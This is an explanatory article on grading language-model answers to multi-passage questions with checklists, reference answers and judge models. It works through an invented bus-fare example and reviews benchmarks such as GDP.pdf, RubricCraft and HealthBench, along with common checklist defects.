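# Grading language-model answers to multi-passage questions with checklists and reference answers

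## Grading an answer against a checklist

In checklist grading, an evaluator lists in advance what a good answer to an open-ended question must contain, as separate statements, and then checks the answer against each one. School examiners have long marked papers in a similar way. Researchers now use the method to test language models, and often have a second language model do the marking.

Checklist grading is most useful where a good answer can take many forms, as with multi-passage questions. These are open-ended questions whose answers must combine information from two or more texts, tables or charts. The materials supplied with a question are its source set. A question that comes with several documents may not qualify, because one of them may be enough to answer it. *BizCompass* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for business reasoning, has a good rule for this, which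 is to count a source only if removing it would change the answer.

### The bus-fare example

In an invented example, the question is whether a rise in bus fares caused the year's fall in ridership. In Passage A, a newspaper column from December, the author writes that fares rose in June and have stayed up since, and blames them for the fall. In Passage B, a notice, the bus company announces that two routes will close from March to August. A chart shows ridership falling from March and recovering in September.

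All three sources pass the *BizCompass* test. Without the chart, a reader couldn't tell that ridership fell before fares rose. Without Passage A, they wouldn't know when fares rose, and without Passage B, they wouldn't have a rival explanation. Someone who read only Passage A would probably answer yes.

The evaluator begins with a reference answer: a model answer, usually the work of an expert, that shows what a fully correct response contains. For the bus question it might read:

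> No, the fare rise did not start the fall in ridership, because ridership began dropping in March and fares went up only in June. Two routes were closed from March to August, and ridership recovered in September although fares stayed up, which suggests that the closures caused the fall. The fare rise may have made it worse, but these sources do not allow an exact split between the two effects.

### Exact matching, word overlap and the overall mark

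The grading method that takes the least work is exact matching, which gives credit only if the answer is the same as a stored key. It works well for short, fixed answers. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (2026) uses it partly because it gives the same result every time. The questions in that benchmark also require work across several sources, but over 95% of the answers are numbers. Exact matching would not work for the bus question. An evaluator could store the word "no" as the key, but then a bare "no" would get full credit even if it was a guess, and an answer that gave its reasons would get none because it would not match the key.

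Word-overlap metrics are less strict and measure how much of an answer's wording also appears in the reference answer. ROUGE-L, a widely used one, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence is *L* words long, the reference *m* words and the answer *n* words, then recall is *L/m*, precision is *L/n*, and their harmonic mean is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*).

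The second sentence of the reference answer above has 17 words. A model might write, "The fall in ridership began after the fare rise, so the fare rise did start it." This answer is wrong, but 15 of its 16 words match the reference sentence in order, so it scores 30/33, or 0.91. Another model might write, "Passengers were already leaving in March; tickets only got dearer in June." This answer is right, but it shares only the word "in" with the reference sentence, so it scores 2/29, or 0.07.

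Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) rejected overlap scoring for *GDP.pdf*, their benchmark of professional questions about PDF documents, because an answer can closely match the reference and still be wrong. They describe an answer that lists nearly the same companies as the reference, in nearly the same words, but is completely wrong because it includes the one company that a footnote rules out.

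Krishna and colleagues had already shown in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) that ROUGE-L can score non-answers above real attempts. They used ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. On the validation questions, copying out the question five times scored 20.0, higher than two real question-answering systems, which scored 16.1 and 18.5. A random answer to a different question scored 16.2. The team's own system scored 24.4, while the longest human answer to each question scored only 21.2 when compared with the other human answers. Yet when people chose between that system's answers and the human ones, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%.

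Later work mostly agrees, except on factual questions. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings for answers from seven language models. On open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, the correlation between ROUGE-L and the human ratings ran from −0.14 to 0.29, depending on which model had written the answers (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). A judge from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, given detailed instructions, reached 0.55 to 0.84. But on factual questions drawn from Wikipedia pages, ROUGE-L did better than that judge for all seven models. Word overlap is a reasonable measure when good answers tend to use the same words, but good answers to multi-passage questions that ask for an argument seldom do.

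*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives a grader a reference answer and two long responses, and asks it to pick the better response or declare a tie. ROUGE agreed with the expert annotators 52.6% of the time. A rule based only on length agreed with them 47.7% of the time, and a new group of annotators with doctorates 79.9%.

A judge who reads for meaning can allow for differences in wording, and the simplest thing to ask for is a single mark out of ten. Teachers of writing call this holistic scoring, which Haswell and Elliot define as giving one value to a whole essay without marking its aspects separately. Alam, Syfullah and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal examination answer data*, observe that a total does not show which required parts a student demonstrated, left out or only partly managed. An answer to the bus question that gives every date correctly but wrongly names fares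 as the cause could get six, and so could one that gets the causal argument right but gives no dates.

Overall judgments by language models have also agreed only moderately with people. In the comparisons by Fan and colleagues, the best judge model made the same choice as the experts 60.9% of the time, though the judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better. *MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, tested how well several methods reproduced human rankings of answers to Chinese questions. On one dataset, the rank correlation with the human order was 0.13 for ROUGE-L, 0.33 for a judge model that scored each answer alone, and 0.45 for the paper's own method. That method splits the reference answer into key points for factual questions and has a model rank the answers side by side for the rest. Side-by-side ranking on its own reached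 0.41, so the key points can explain only part of the improvement.

Dividing a mark into parts does not always bring it closer to expert opinion. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) reports that education studies comparing whole marks with marks divided into parts have produced mixed and inconclusive evidence. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites a study of legal tasks in which rubric scores had a correlation of 0.15 with the true order of quality, while comparing whole answers in pairs had a correlation of 0.91. The stronger argument for a checklist is that anyone can see which items an answer lost marks on and dispute them.

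### From source set to score

A checklist is the list of separately marked statements that an evaluator uses to grade one question. Many papers call it a rubric. Each statement on it is an item, or in many papers a criterion, and the marker records it as met or not met, or sometimes as partly met. For the bus question the checklist has seven items:

1. The fall began in March.
2. Fares rose in June.
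3. Two routes stayed closed from March to August.
4. The fall preceded the fare rise, so fares cannot have started it.
5. Ridership recovered while fares stayed up, which points to the closures.
6. The sources do not allow an exact separation of the two effects.
7. Penalty: the answer states that the fare rise caused the fall.

For GDP.pdf, a professional submits a document from their own work, a question about it and a first draft of the reference answer. Several language models then attempt the question, and the question is kept only if at least two of them fail badly, by giving a materially wrong answer, missing the decisive evidence or making something up. The professional writes the checklist items, which cover the facts an answer must contain, the wordings that count as equivalent and the claims an answer must not make.

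Before using the checklist, Garre and colleagues test it on the reference answer, which must pass, and on a deliberately bad answer, which must fail the item most central to the question. In the bus example, the reference answer meets items 1 to 6 and avoids the penalty, while a bare "yes, higher fares drove passengers away" meets none of the six items and incurs the penalty. If either answer got a different result, the checklist would be at fault.

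The language model under test receives the source set and the question, then writes its answer. Suppose it writes: "Yes. Fares rose in June and drove passengers away. The closure of two routes from March to August made things worse." A person could mark this answer, but at scale the marking is usually done by another language model, called a judge model. Papers on training often call it a verifier. In GDP.pdf, the judge is Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which receives the checklist items one at a time and returns pass or fail for each.

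For the answer just given, the judge should mark items 2 and 3 as met and items 1, 4, 5 and 6 as not met. Item 1 fails because the answer gives no date for the start of the fall. Item 7 applies because the answer attributes the fall to the fare rise outright. The answer therefore earns two of the six creditable items, minus a penalty for item 7 whose size depends on the scoring rule. Under the simplest rules, which have no penalties, the score for a question is the share of items met, and a model's score is the average over all questions. Garre and colleagues use a stricter measure, ranking models by the share of questions on which an answer meets every item. By that measure, the best of seventeen models scored 30.7% on their questions in July 2026.

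### Where the method came from

The word "rubric" and the practice of grading with one both come from schools. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to educational measurement, where specialists distinguish holistic marking from analytic marking, which scores several aspects of a piece of work separately. Checklists take this division to its limit by breaking the grade into yes-or-no items. Analytic marking was partly a response to doubts about examiners' reliability. Meadows and Billington, reviewing research on the reliability of marking, note that Starch and Elliott were already studying the problem in 1912, and that the public has since had more confidence in examination marks than the evidence supports. Walland and Benton (2026) report in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* that essays in England are commonly marked analytically by one examiner,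 and that critics still question how reliable the result is.

A second source of checklist grading is research on search engines. In 2003 Ellen Voorhees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology needed a way to grade computer systems on questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?", which have no single correct string. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, she had assessors list "information nuggets", facts that an assessor could judge, yes or no, to be in a response. Assessors then marked as vital the nuggets that any good definition must include. For Reeve, one assessor listed six nuggets and marked three as vital: that he was an actor, his accident, and his treatment. A response that mentioned only the first two of these had a recall of two thirds.

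In Voorhees's pilot, two assessors graded the same eight systems using both overall marks and nuggets. When they gave marks from 0 to 10 for content and organisation, their rankings agreed only on the top two places. When they used nuggets, their rankings were identical except that two systems with almost equal scores swapped places. The pilot had just 25 questions, so this result is only suggestive. The pilot also showed that a system could score perfectly by returning the entire document collection, which would contain every nugget, so Voorhees marked down responses that ran beyond 100 characters for each nugget they contained. Definition questions then became part of the main task at TREC, a regular public comparison of search systems, as Voorhees (2003) describes in *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track*.

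People who evaluated automatic summaries were counting facts at about the same time. At the Document Understanding Conference, a person wrote a 100-word model summary, software split it into clauses, and a judge estimated what percentage of each clause's meaning the competing summary expressed. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), Nenkova and Passonneau found that judges who repeated the task agreed with their earlier estimates only 82% of the time, and that some human summaries scored as low as 0.1 while some machine summaries scored 0.5. They attributed much of these problems to using a single model summary, since capable writers choose different facts.

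Nenkova and Passonneau's pyramid method collects several human summaries of the same documents and weights each fact by the number of summaries that contain it. In four summaries of news about the Lockerbie bombing, all four writers mentioned that two Libyans stood accused, so that fact had a weight of four. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so that fact had a weight of three. Nenkova and Passonneau found that scores became stable only with at least five summaries. Most checklists today are based on a single reference answer, so a fact may be on the list because one expert happened to think of it.

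Language models later did the reading instead of people. In *Pencils Down! Automatic Rubric-based Evaluation of Retrieve/Generate Systems*, Farzi and Dietz (2024) broke each search query into short test questions and had a model grade how well a passage answered each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. They compare writing the test questions to designing a rubric for essays, and want people to keep control of that part.

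### How common it is

Until recently, only a minority of benchmarks used this method. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of their scoring. A judge model, with or without a checklist, did some of the scoring in 17.1% and all of it in 3.1%.

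By the middle of 2026, judge models and yes-or-no checklists had become common. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call judge models the dominant way of evaluating language models, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes yes-or-no items as widely used in systems that check model output. Chen and colleagues' survey tabulates 28 benchmarks that use rubrics, all from 2025 or 2026, and classes ten of them as using yes-or-no items. The benchmarks cover medicine, law, finance, research reports, images and audio. The largest medical one, HealthBench, has 48,562 items from 262 physicians. The table is a selection, so it doesn't show what share of all new benchmarks work this way. A later example, *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which appeared in November, applies yes-or-no items and a judge model to questions about spreadsheets.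 It grades only the final message and ignores any file the model produces along the way.

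## Writing the reference answer and the checklist

Before anyone can mark an answer, someone has to work out the correct answer, decide which parts of it matter, and phrase each part so that a marker can apply it. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later because a judge model can apply a bad checklist item as consistently as a good one.

### Expert authoring in GDP.pdf

One question in GDP.pdf asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, in order. The source is a table that spans several pages. A footnote changes Mastercard's date, which takes the company out of the first five, but most models ignored the footnote and gave a fluent list in the wrong order.

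The professional who submits a question like this adds a note on why the task matters in their work. Garre and colleagues wanted questions that people would really type to an assistant while working. Models then attempt the question, which needs two failures to be kept. An answer that differs from the reference only in wording does not count as a failure.

The team then checks the question itself and drops it if someone could answer it from general knowledge, if it depends on something only the contributor knew, or if its difficulty comes from ambiguous wording rather than from the document. They would probably drop "Were higher fares a problem for the bus company?" because one reader would take it to be about passengers and another about revenue. Good answers to one interpretation would fail a checklist written for the other.

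Next, the expert writes the items. Each one must make sense by itself and refer only to what should or should not appear in the answer. For example, a marker who doesn't have the table can't check "The answer gives the corrected date for Mastercard", but can check "The answer leaves Mastercard out of the five companies" by reading the answer alone. When a question asks for something the document does not contain, such as a redacted figure, the expert writes down what a refusal must include, so a marker can tell a proper refusal from a vague one.

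After tagging the question with the skills it calls for, the team tries the checklist on the reference answer and on a deliberately bad one. If the reference answer fails, an item requires something the expert left out. If a list that wrongly includes Mastercard passes the item about Mastercard, that item is too loose. These tests take little effort and catch slips in wording, but they can't show that the reference answer is correct, because the same expert wrote both the answer and the items.

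### What screening does to the scores

Keeping only questions that models fail makes a benchmark harder and changes what its scores mean. Garre and colleagues acknowledge that their pass rates measure performance on tasks selected to make models fail, not on professional document work in general.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose three models each answer 80% of the candidate questions correctly and fail independently. The evaluator keeps only the questions that at least two of them fail, which are 10.4% of the total (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). Each of these models answered 31% of the kept questions correctly. A fourth model of the same ability that took no part in the screening would still score 80% on them.

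Models' failures are not independent because some questions are hard for every model, so screening will lower the scores of new models too. But the models that did the screening are still at some disadvantage. Garre and colleagues reduce this problem by using a pool of models instead of a fixed pair, so that the questions do not reflect the weaknesses of one model family. Even so, the best model's 30.7% does not estimate how often it would handle an ordinary question from the same offices.

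### Deriving a checklist from a reference answer

A language model can also write the checklist from a finished reference answer. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synergizing Evidence Retrieval and Utilization for Self-Improving Multimodal Scientific Document Reasoning*, did this for 7,000 questions that they used to train a system to answer questions about scientific papers. The model that writes the checklists, which they call a rubric compiler, receives only the question and the reference answer, not the paper or any answers from the system being trained.

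The compiler breaks the reference answer into claims. It splits a claim whenever an answer could state one part and leave out the other, but keeps a comparison or causal link whole if splitting it would destroy the meaning. For each claim, it copies a supporting run of consecutive words from the reference answer.

A claim has a weight of 3 if leaving it out would leave part of the question unanswered, and 1 or 2 if it is a supporting detail. Every checklist needs at least one claim with a weight of 3. The compiler then describes what earns full credit and what earns none, and describes half credit only where a meaningful halfway answer exists. Finally, it checks that the reference answer meets every item and that no two items reward the same content. It normally writes one to eight items and is instructed not to pad the list.

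The second sentence of the bus-fare reference answer reads: "Two routes were closed from March to August, and ridership recovered in September although fares stayed up, which suggests that the closures caused the fall." Under these rules it might produce two items:

| Item | Supporting quotation | Weight | Full credit | Half credit | No credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes stayed closed from March to August. | "Two routes were closed from March to August" | 2 | Reports the closures and both months | Reports the closures but leaves out one or both months | Leaves out the closures or gives wrong months |
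| Ridership recovered while fares stayed up, which points to the closures. | "ridership recovered in September although fares stayed up, which suggests that the closures caused the fall" | 3 | Uses the recovery as evidence for the closures | Reports the recovery and the unchanged fares but draws no conclusion | Leaves out the recovery, or blames the closures without giving this evidence |

The second item has the higher weight because the question asks about the cause. It is also harder to write, because an answer could mention the recovery without drawing the conclusion. The item therefore keeps the evidence and the conclusion together and gives half credit for the evidence alone. Splitting it in two would also separate these cases, but an answer could then meet the item "the closures caused the fall" by guessing. Adding the conclusion as a third item would reward the same content twice,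 so the writer should remove any such item in the last check.

The quotations keep the compiler from adding requirements that aren't in the reference answer. For example, an item stating that the company closed the routes to save money might sound reasonable, but nothing in the reference answer supports it.

Item 7 on the bus checklist, the penalty for blaming the fare rise, would have to be rewritten because the compiler has no separate penalties. It instead includes errors in the conditions for giving an item no credit. In Nie and colleagues' example, according to the reference answer, a program for detecting objects in 3D scenes works indoors and outdoors with the same settings. An answer claiming that it needs separate settings gets no credit for that item but keeps its credit for the others.

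Three master's students in artificial intelligence reviewed the finished checklists and settled disagreements by discussion. Nie and colleagues do not report how many items the students changed, so it is hard to tell how well the compiler follows its instructions without their corrections.

### Items from other sources

A compiler can only find what the reference answer already contains. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used a broader source, survey articles, in which researchers review the published work on a topic. A language model read sections of surveys from 75 fields and wrote questions and reference answers from them. About 21,400 questions remained after filtering. The model had to base each question on at least three sentences of the survey, and it used only sections with at least three citations. Many questions therefore require information from several papers, although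 they come without a source set.

The same model then wrote two sets of checklist items, one based on the question and the reference answer, and the other based on only the question and what the model had learned in training. For each question, Yifei and colleagues also pooled both sets, removed duplicates and kept the eight items that the model ranked most important. About 61% of the items on these combined lists came from the surveys.

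Thirty-one annotators with PhD-level expertise, about half of them in language processing, rated all three versions. The source of the items made little difference to their perceived importance. For each version, the annotators thought 84% to 86% of items deserved at least a sentence in the answer. The error rate varied more and was highest for the items written from memory, 11% of which the annotators flagged as empty, wrong or unclear. Some of these items tested for a citation to a paper that does not exist.

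A weak item can also pass this kind of review. Yifei and colleagues introduce their method with a question about how the frequency of terms in a model's training data affects its numerical reasoning. One checklist item requires the answer to discuss the correlation between the two, which almost any answer on the topic would do. The team used a filter to catch items that restate the question, but an item needed only one substantive word that was not in the question to pass, and "correlation" was enough.

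In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people write all the questions and checklists. One person drafts a question and its checklist, a second gives feedback until the two agree, and a third independently reviews the result and makes final changes. No language model suggests items at any stage, because people who start from a model's draft may stay too close to it. The benchmark has 101 questions and 2,593 checklist items, and took over 2,800 hours of human work, including writing and reviewing the questions. That is about 28 hours per question, or a little over an hour per item.

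Some items cover points that the question does not mention but a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Others describe likely errors and carry negative weights. The writers also separate mandatory items, which an adequate answer needs, from optional ones, which distinguish a strong answer from an adequate one.

Sharma and colleagues use "expert" loosely, to mean someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is skilled at designing and evaluating tasks. The writers chose subjects they were familiar with but were not necessarily specialists in them, so an engineer may have written the checklist for a history question. GDP.pdf probably draws on more subject expertise, because its contributors write about documents from their own jobs.

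Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model could improve the wording of finished items. Adding a few short examples to an item slightly raised agreement between judge models and people, but having a language model expand and rephrase the items lowered it by about 20 percentage points.

Another approach is to look at how attempted answers differ. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, illustrate this with an invented spreadsheet task in which a user asks for a column of totals. One attempt fills the column with formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. A checklist that covers only the column and the correct sums would score both attempts the same, although only the formulas will update when the figures change. Someone who reads just the task could easily overlook this difference, but it is obvious when the two attempts are side by side.

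The bus checklist has a gap of this kind. Suppose that two answers get the dates and the argument right and blame the closures, but one adds that the fare rise had no effect, while the other adds that it may have made things a little worse. Neither mentions that the sources do not allow an exact split, so both miss item 6 and receive equal scores. But the sources do not support the first answer's claim about fares. Comparing the two suggests a new item: the answer does not rule out a smaller effect from fares.

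In RubricCraft, one model marks each attempt against a draft checklist and records its evidence. Another model looks for differences between attempts that no item covers, items that fail good work, and items that a marker could not decide. A third model revises the checklist. Hasanbeig and colleagues used 259 spreadsheet tasks to compare the resulting checklists with ones that the same model had written from the task and the original workbook alone. They counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it had to fill in or correct matched the reference workbook. Of the wrong outputs, 29.5% passed the RubricCraft checklists and 42.6% passed the other checklists.

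This is a real improvement, but it came mainly from a better prompt and from access to the changes that the reference workbook makes to the original, rather than from comparing attempts. In that test the system revised each checklist using only one attempt, and the unrevised drafts did about as well. When Hasanbeig and colleagues used attempts from three families of models instead, they found problems in 20 checklists that the single attempt had not revealed. AI reviewers examined 19 of the resulting revisions and judged that 11 improved the checklist, 4 were neutral and 4 made it worse. This is some evidence that comparing attempts finds missing items, but it covers only spreadsheets and a small number of cases.

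### How model-written checklists compare with expert ones

Expert checklists are expensive, so several teams have measured how closely model-written checklists match them. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, write checklists for questions from HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. Given only the question, the model missed 56% of the items on the human checklists, and 56% of its own items matched nothing on them. Two items counted as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model could also see human checklists for similar questions, the rates fell to 41% and 42%, but the model repeated itself more.

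Dhole and Agichtein call the unmatched items hallucinations, but not all of them are mistakes, because a useful item that the human writers had not thought of would also be unmatched. It matters more whether the two lists lead to the same scores. For 300 HealthBench questions, Dhole and Agichtein had a judge model mark human-written answers with both lists. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 for checklists written from the question alone and 0.55 for those written with similar examples.

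The averages were further apart. Physicians' checklists gave the answers an average score of 0.37, while the model's checklists, written from the question alone, gave them −0.04. One example in the paper, a question from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit, suggests a reason. The model's list has five items with positive points and five with negative points, but the negative items all describe good conduct, such as not playing down the urgency. If a judge marked the items as written, an answer that did everything right would earn 17 points and lose 17. These reversed signs look more serious than the problem Dhole and Agichtein describe, which is that the list is too generic.

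*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model, GPT-5.1, and a longer procedure. The model writes five drafts of the checklist, and the system keeps the one whose items best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds missing items, partly by writing deliberately bad answers and looking for faults that the checklist misses. Finally, it deletes items that the weak model's answers meet clearly more often than the strong model's, and items that an evasive answer could meet.

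Tkachenko and colleagues tested the generated checklists on four benchmarks that have expert checklists, covering professional, consumer and medical questions. Eight models answered each question, and a judge model scored the answers once with the generated checklist and once with the expert one. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the next best method and 0.359 for a single draft from GPT-5.1. The deliberately bad answers added 0.026, the largest gain from any one step, while choosing the best of five drafts added only 0.005.

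Even the highest of these correlations, 0.516, leaves a lot of room for the two lists to rank answers differently. It was on a set of finance and law questions for which the model also received an expert's step-by-step reasoning, which made its job easier than working from the question alone. On the same questions, the correlation for another team's checklist generator rose from 0.226 to 0.353 when it received that reasoning and some example answers.

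The expert checklists are also imperfect. Tkachenko and colleagues left out one benchmark's chemistry questions because the expert items were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that the physicians' answers in HealthBench did not score highly on the physicians' checklists. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from flaws in the experts' checklists, and a fair comparison would also need to measure how well two experts' checklists for the same question agree.

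*RubricBench* (2026) also lets researchers compare checklists with people's preferences. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen so that superficial features such as length and formatting often point to the worse one. Experts wrote yes-or-no items for each pair from the instruction alone, so that the answers could not influence them. When Tkachenko and colleagues scored these pairs with generated checklists, their own method favoured the answer people preferred 59.8% of the time, excluding pairs with nearly equal scores. The other methods ranged from 52.4% to 59.3%, and guessing would give 50%. The pairs are deliberately difficult, but evaluators most need checklists for pairs like these.

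Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve generated checklists. This seems right, and it still takes less time than writing checklists from scratch. But it loses the protection against anchoring that Sharma and colleagues wanted, because reviewers may accept a reasonable-looking list without asking what is missing from it.

### Common defects

Overlapping items are among the easiest defects to introduce. In the childbirth example, the list that the model wrote with the help of similar checklists awards 10 points for advising an urgent transfer and deducts 10 for failing to stress it. An answer that leaves out the transfer therefore ends up 20 points behind one that includes it. Comparing the wording of items to remove duplicates may miss this overlap, because one item describes a merit and the other a fault. The physicians' list for the same question has a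 similar pair. Sometimes the overlap is deliberate. On the bus checklist, for example, an answer that blames the fare rise fails item 4 and also incurs the penalty in item 7. The evaluator should at least know that the answer loses marks twice for the same error.

Other items assume one wording. The first item on the bus checklist is that the fall began in March. An answer might give the same date by stating that passengers began leaving three months before fares rose in June, but a marker who looks for the word "March" would fail it. The GDP.pdf experts list the wordings that count as equivalent, while Nie and colleagues' compiler has a general instruction to accept answers with the same meaning. A list is easier to apply consistently, but it needs a reminder that other wordings may also be acceptable.

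Valid answers that take a different route from the reference are harder to allow for. One of Hasanbeig and colleagues' tasks was to replace fixed values in a financial model with formulas. One output reasonably linked a cell to another that held the same value, but the reference workbook had left the first cell unchanged. The benchmark's automatic comparison failed the output, while RubricCraft's checklist, which had an item accepting equivalent links, gave it full marks. On the bus question, an answer could reject the columnist's explanation using only the order of events or only the September recovery. An evaluator who thinks that either argument is enough should write one item that accepts either, because separate items would penalise a sound answer for using only one.

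Asking a language model whether a checklist is sound is a weak safeguard. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list nine kinds of defect, including redundant items, rigid items and compound items, which require two or more things at once. They introduced eight of these into 60 expert-written checklists and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect in each list or report that there was none. The model was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged checklists as sound. A simple statistical classifier identified 75.0% of the defects, but it could compare each damaged checklist with the original, which an evaluator with a new checklist cannot do.

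Aich and colleagues also found that 10 of 48 expert checklists tended to give more weight to less essential items. However, a language model playing five expert characters judged what was essential, so the experts who wrote the checklists may have been right in some of these cases.

Errors in the reference answer are the most damaging defect because they make correct answers fail. Suppose the expert misreads the chart and writes that ridership began to fall in February. The checklist then requires February. Both of GDP.pdf's tests still give the expected result, because the reference answer passes its own checklist and a bare "yes" fails. A compiler would copy the error along with its supporting quotation. Someone would have to check the chart again to catch it.

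This happens in real benchmarks. AI reviewers examined 19 RubricCraft revisions and found the reference workbook itself wrong in 11. Attempts from several models had exposed a problem in these tasks, so the rate across all tasks is probably much lower. But screening for questions that models fail selects for such tasks. In the invented example with three models, suppose 3% of the candidate questions have a wrong reference answer, and every model's answer to those questions is marked as a failure. All of those questions would survive the screening, along with only 10.4% of the sound ones, so about 23% of the finished benchmark would have a wrong reference answer.

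Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest that when models from different families agree with each other and disagree with the reference, someone should check the reference before penalising the models. Such agreement is a good reason to recheck the source, but not to change the answer automatically, because models can share a mistake. One of the revisions that made a checklist worse led it to accept a mistake that all three models had made. In GDP.pdf, Garre and colleagues asked models about drilling a certain titanium pipe, and every model recommended brad-point bits, which is reasonable general advice but contrary to the advice in the document the models were reading.

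## How items test reading, chart interpretation and inference

A checklist of true, well-worded items can still test little more than copying. On the bus checklist, an answer can meet three of the six creditable items by repeating facts (the fall began in March, fares rose in June, two routes stayed closed until August) without stating whether fares caused the fall. An evaluator needs to know what each item requires an answer to do in order to interpret a score.

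### Six kinds of item

| What the answer must do | Bus-fare example | Example from GDP.pdf |
|---|---|---|
| Report a stated fact | Fares rose in June (item 2) | Give the inheritance pattern of a genetic disorder |
| Read a value or trend from a chart | The fall began in March (item 1) | Read a light level off a plot in a datasheet |
| Link a footnote or definition to the text it changes | None | Leave Mastercard out of the first five companies |
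| Reconcile conflicting sources | Do not repeat the columnist's claim that fares caused the fall (item 7) | Use the amended section of a deed, not the original |
| Draw a conclusion no source states | The recovery points to the closures (item 5) | Work out that an exclusion rules out an insurance claim |
| Say that the sources do not settle the matter | The two effects cannot be separated exactly (item 6) | Say that a figure is redacted |

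The bus checklist has no item about a footnote, but a small change to the sources would call for one. If a note under the chart said that the September figure included school buses for the first time, the recovery would be much weaker evidence for the closures, and a good checklist would require the answer to say so.

Items 4 and 5 are inference items. An answer meets them only if it draws a conclusion that no single source states. *KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), a multiple-choice benchmark on the close reading of literature, defines multi-hop reasoning in almost the same way.

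Whether an item tests inference depends on the source passages as well as its wording. If the bus company had written its notice afterwards and blamed the closures for the fall, an answer could meet item 5 by quoting the notice. Even item 3, which looks like a stated fact, requires a small inference, because Passage B announces the closures in advance and meeting the item means assuming that they went ahead.

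Human reading tests use similar categories. PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, divided reading into three broad tasks in 2009: finding information, integrating and interpreting it, and reflecting on it. The OECD's *PISA 2009 Assessment Framework* (2009) gives each sample question a category, a statement of what it is meant to test, and a guide for markers. In one question, classed as "integrate and interpret", students must infer why the characters in a story behave as they do. Markers give credit for answers that mention that films are fictional or, more specifically, that actors reappear after they have "died".

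The guide also allows students to quote the text. This is reasonable for a student who writes one or two lines, because choosing the right sentence shows that they have seen the connection, but it would be a poor rule for a language model that can quote half the passage.

For the 2018 test, the OECD put more emphasis on questions with several texts by different authors. Students had to search across the texts, combine them to draw inferences, and assess their quality. The table above has no row for assessing quality, and checklists for multi-passage questions could test it more often. For the bus question, an item might require the answer to point out that the columnist asserts a link between fares and ridership without supporting it.

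The OECD also lists drawing inferences among the basic reading processes, along with fluent reading and literal interpretation. Nearly all reading involves small inferences like the one in item 3, so a checklist writer should use the label "inference item" only for conclusions that a competent reader could miss.

### GDP.pdf's eleven skills

Garre and colleagues use a finer classification, with eleven skills in three tiers:

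| Tier | Skill | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction and grounding | Correctness and completeness | Extract all the text the answer needs, without changing any facts |
| | Grounding | Assert only what the PDF supports |
| | Spatial awareness | Know where things are on the page |
| Comprehension | Semantic reading flow | Read columns, sidebars and callouts in the order a person would |
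| | Typographic hierarchy | Understand headings, bullets and emphasis |
| | Standard table parsing | Keep rows and columns aligned |
| | Chart and multimodal interpretation | Interpret legends, axes and visual marks |
| Advanced reasoning | Complex and multi-page tables | Carry headers and context across page breaks |
| | Cross-referencing | Connect footnotes, appendices and definitions to the text they change |
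| | Artifact and noise | Recognise scan noise, running headers and superseded text |
| | Unsupported queries | State that the information is missing |

The top tier is called advanced reasoning, but none of the eleven is drawing a conclusion that no source states. The benchmark mostly tests whether a model can find the evidence that decides a question and interpret it correctly, which is often difficult in professional documents. The bereavement-leave question, for example, combines cross-referencing with a multi-page table. The reasoning is trivial for anyone who applies the footnote about Mastercard's date.

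Another question asks for the threshold irradiance, a light level, at a given brightness and wavelength. The reader must choose the curve for that wavelength and read a point on it using logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount. The models that failed during screening found the right plot but gave values well outside the range of its curves.

In a property valuation report, the word "PENDING" appears beside three comparable sales, and the user asks whether those sales would change the estimate. The word is in the column for registration dates, and the report already gives the sale prices, so the label doesn't justify a new estimate. In the first round of testing, every model read the word correctly but not the column heading above it, and concluded that the prices were in doubt.

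One insurance question comes closer to testing inference. It asks whether two kinds of cover apply after a collision with a motorhome that someone lives in full time. The policy's main clause suggests they do, but the exclusions rule out vehicles used as residences. Models identified the driver at fault but applied only the main clause. To answer correctly, a reader has to know that policies have exclusions, look for them, and apply them to the facts in the question.

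On questions that the document cannot answer, most models make up a fluent response and score zero. Item 6 on the bus checklist differs slightly because the sources contain plenty of relevant information but not enough to divide the fall between two causes. Checklist writers should treat these cases separately, because "the document does not give this figure" is easy to check, but "the sources do not settle this" is correct only if the answer identifies what they leave open.

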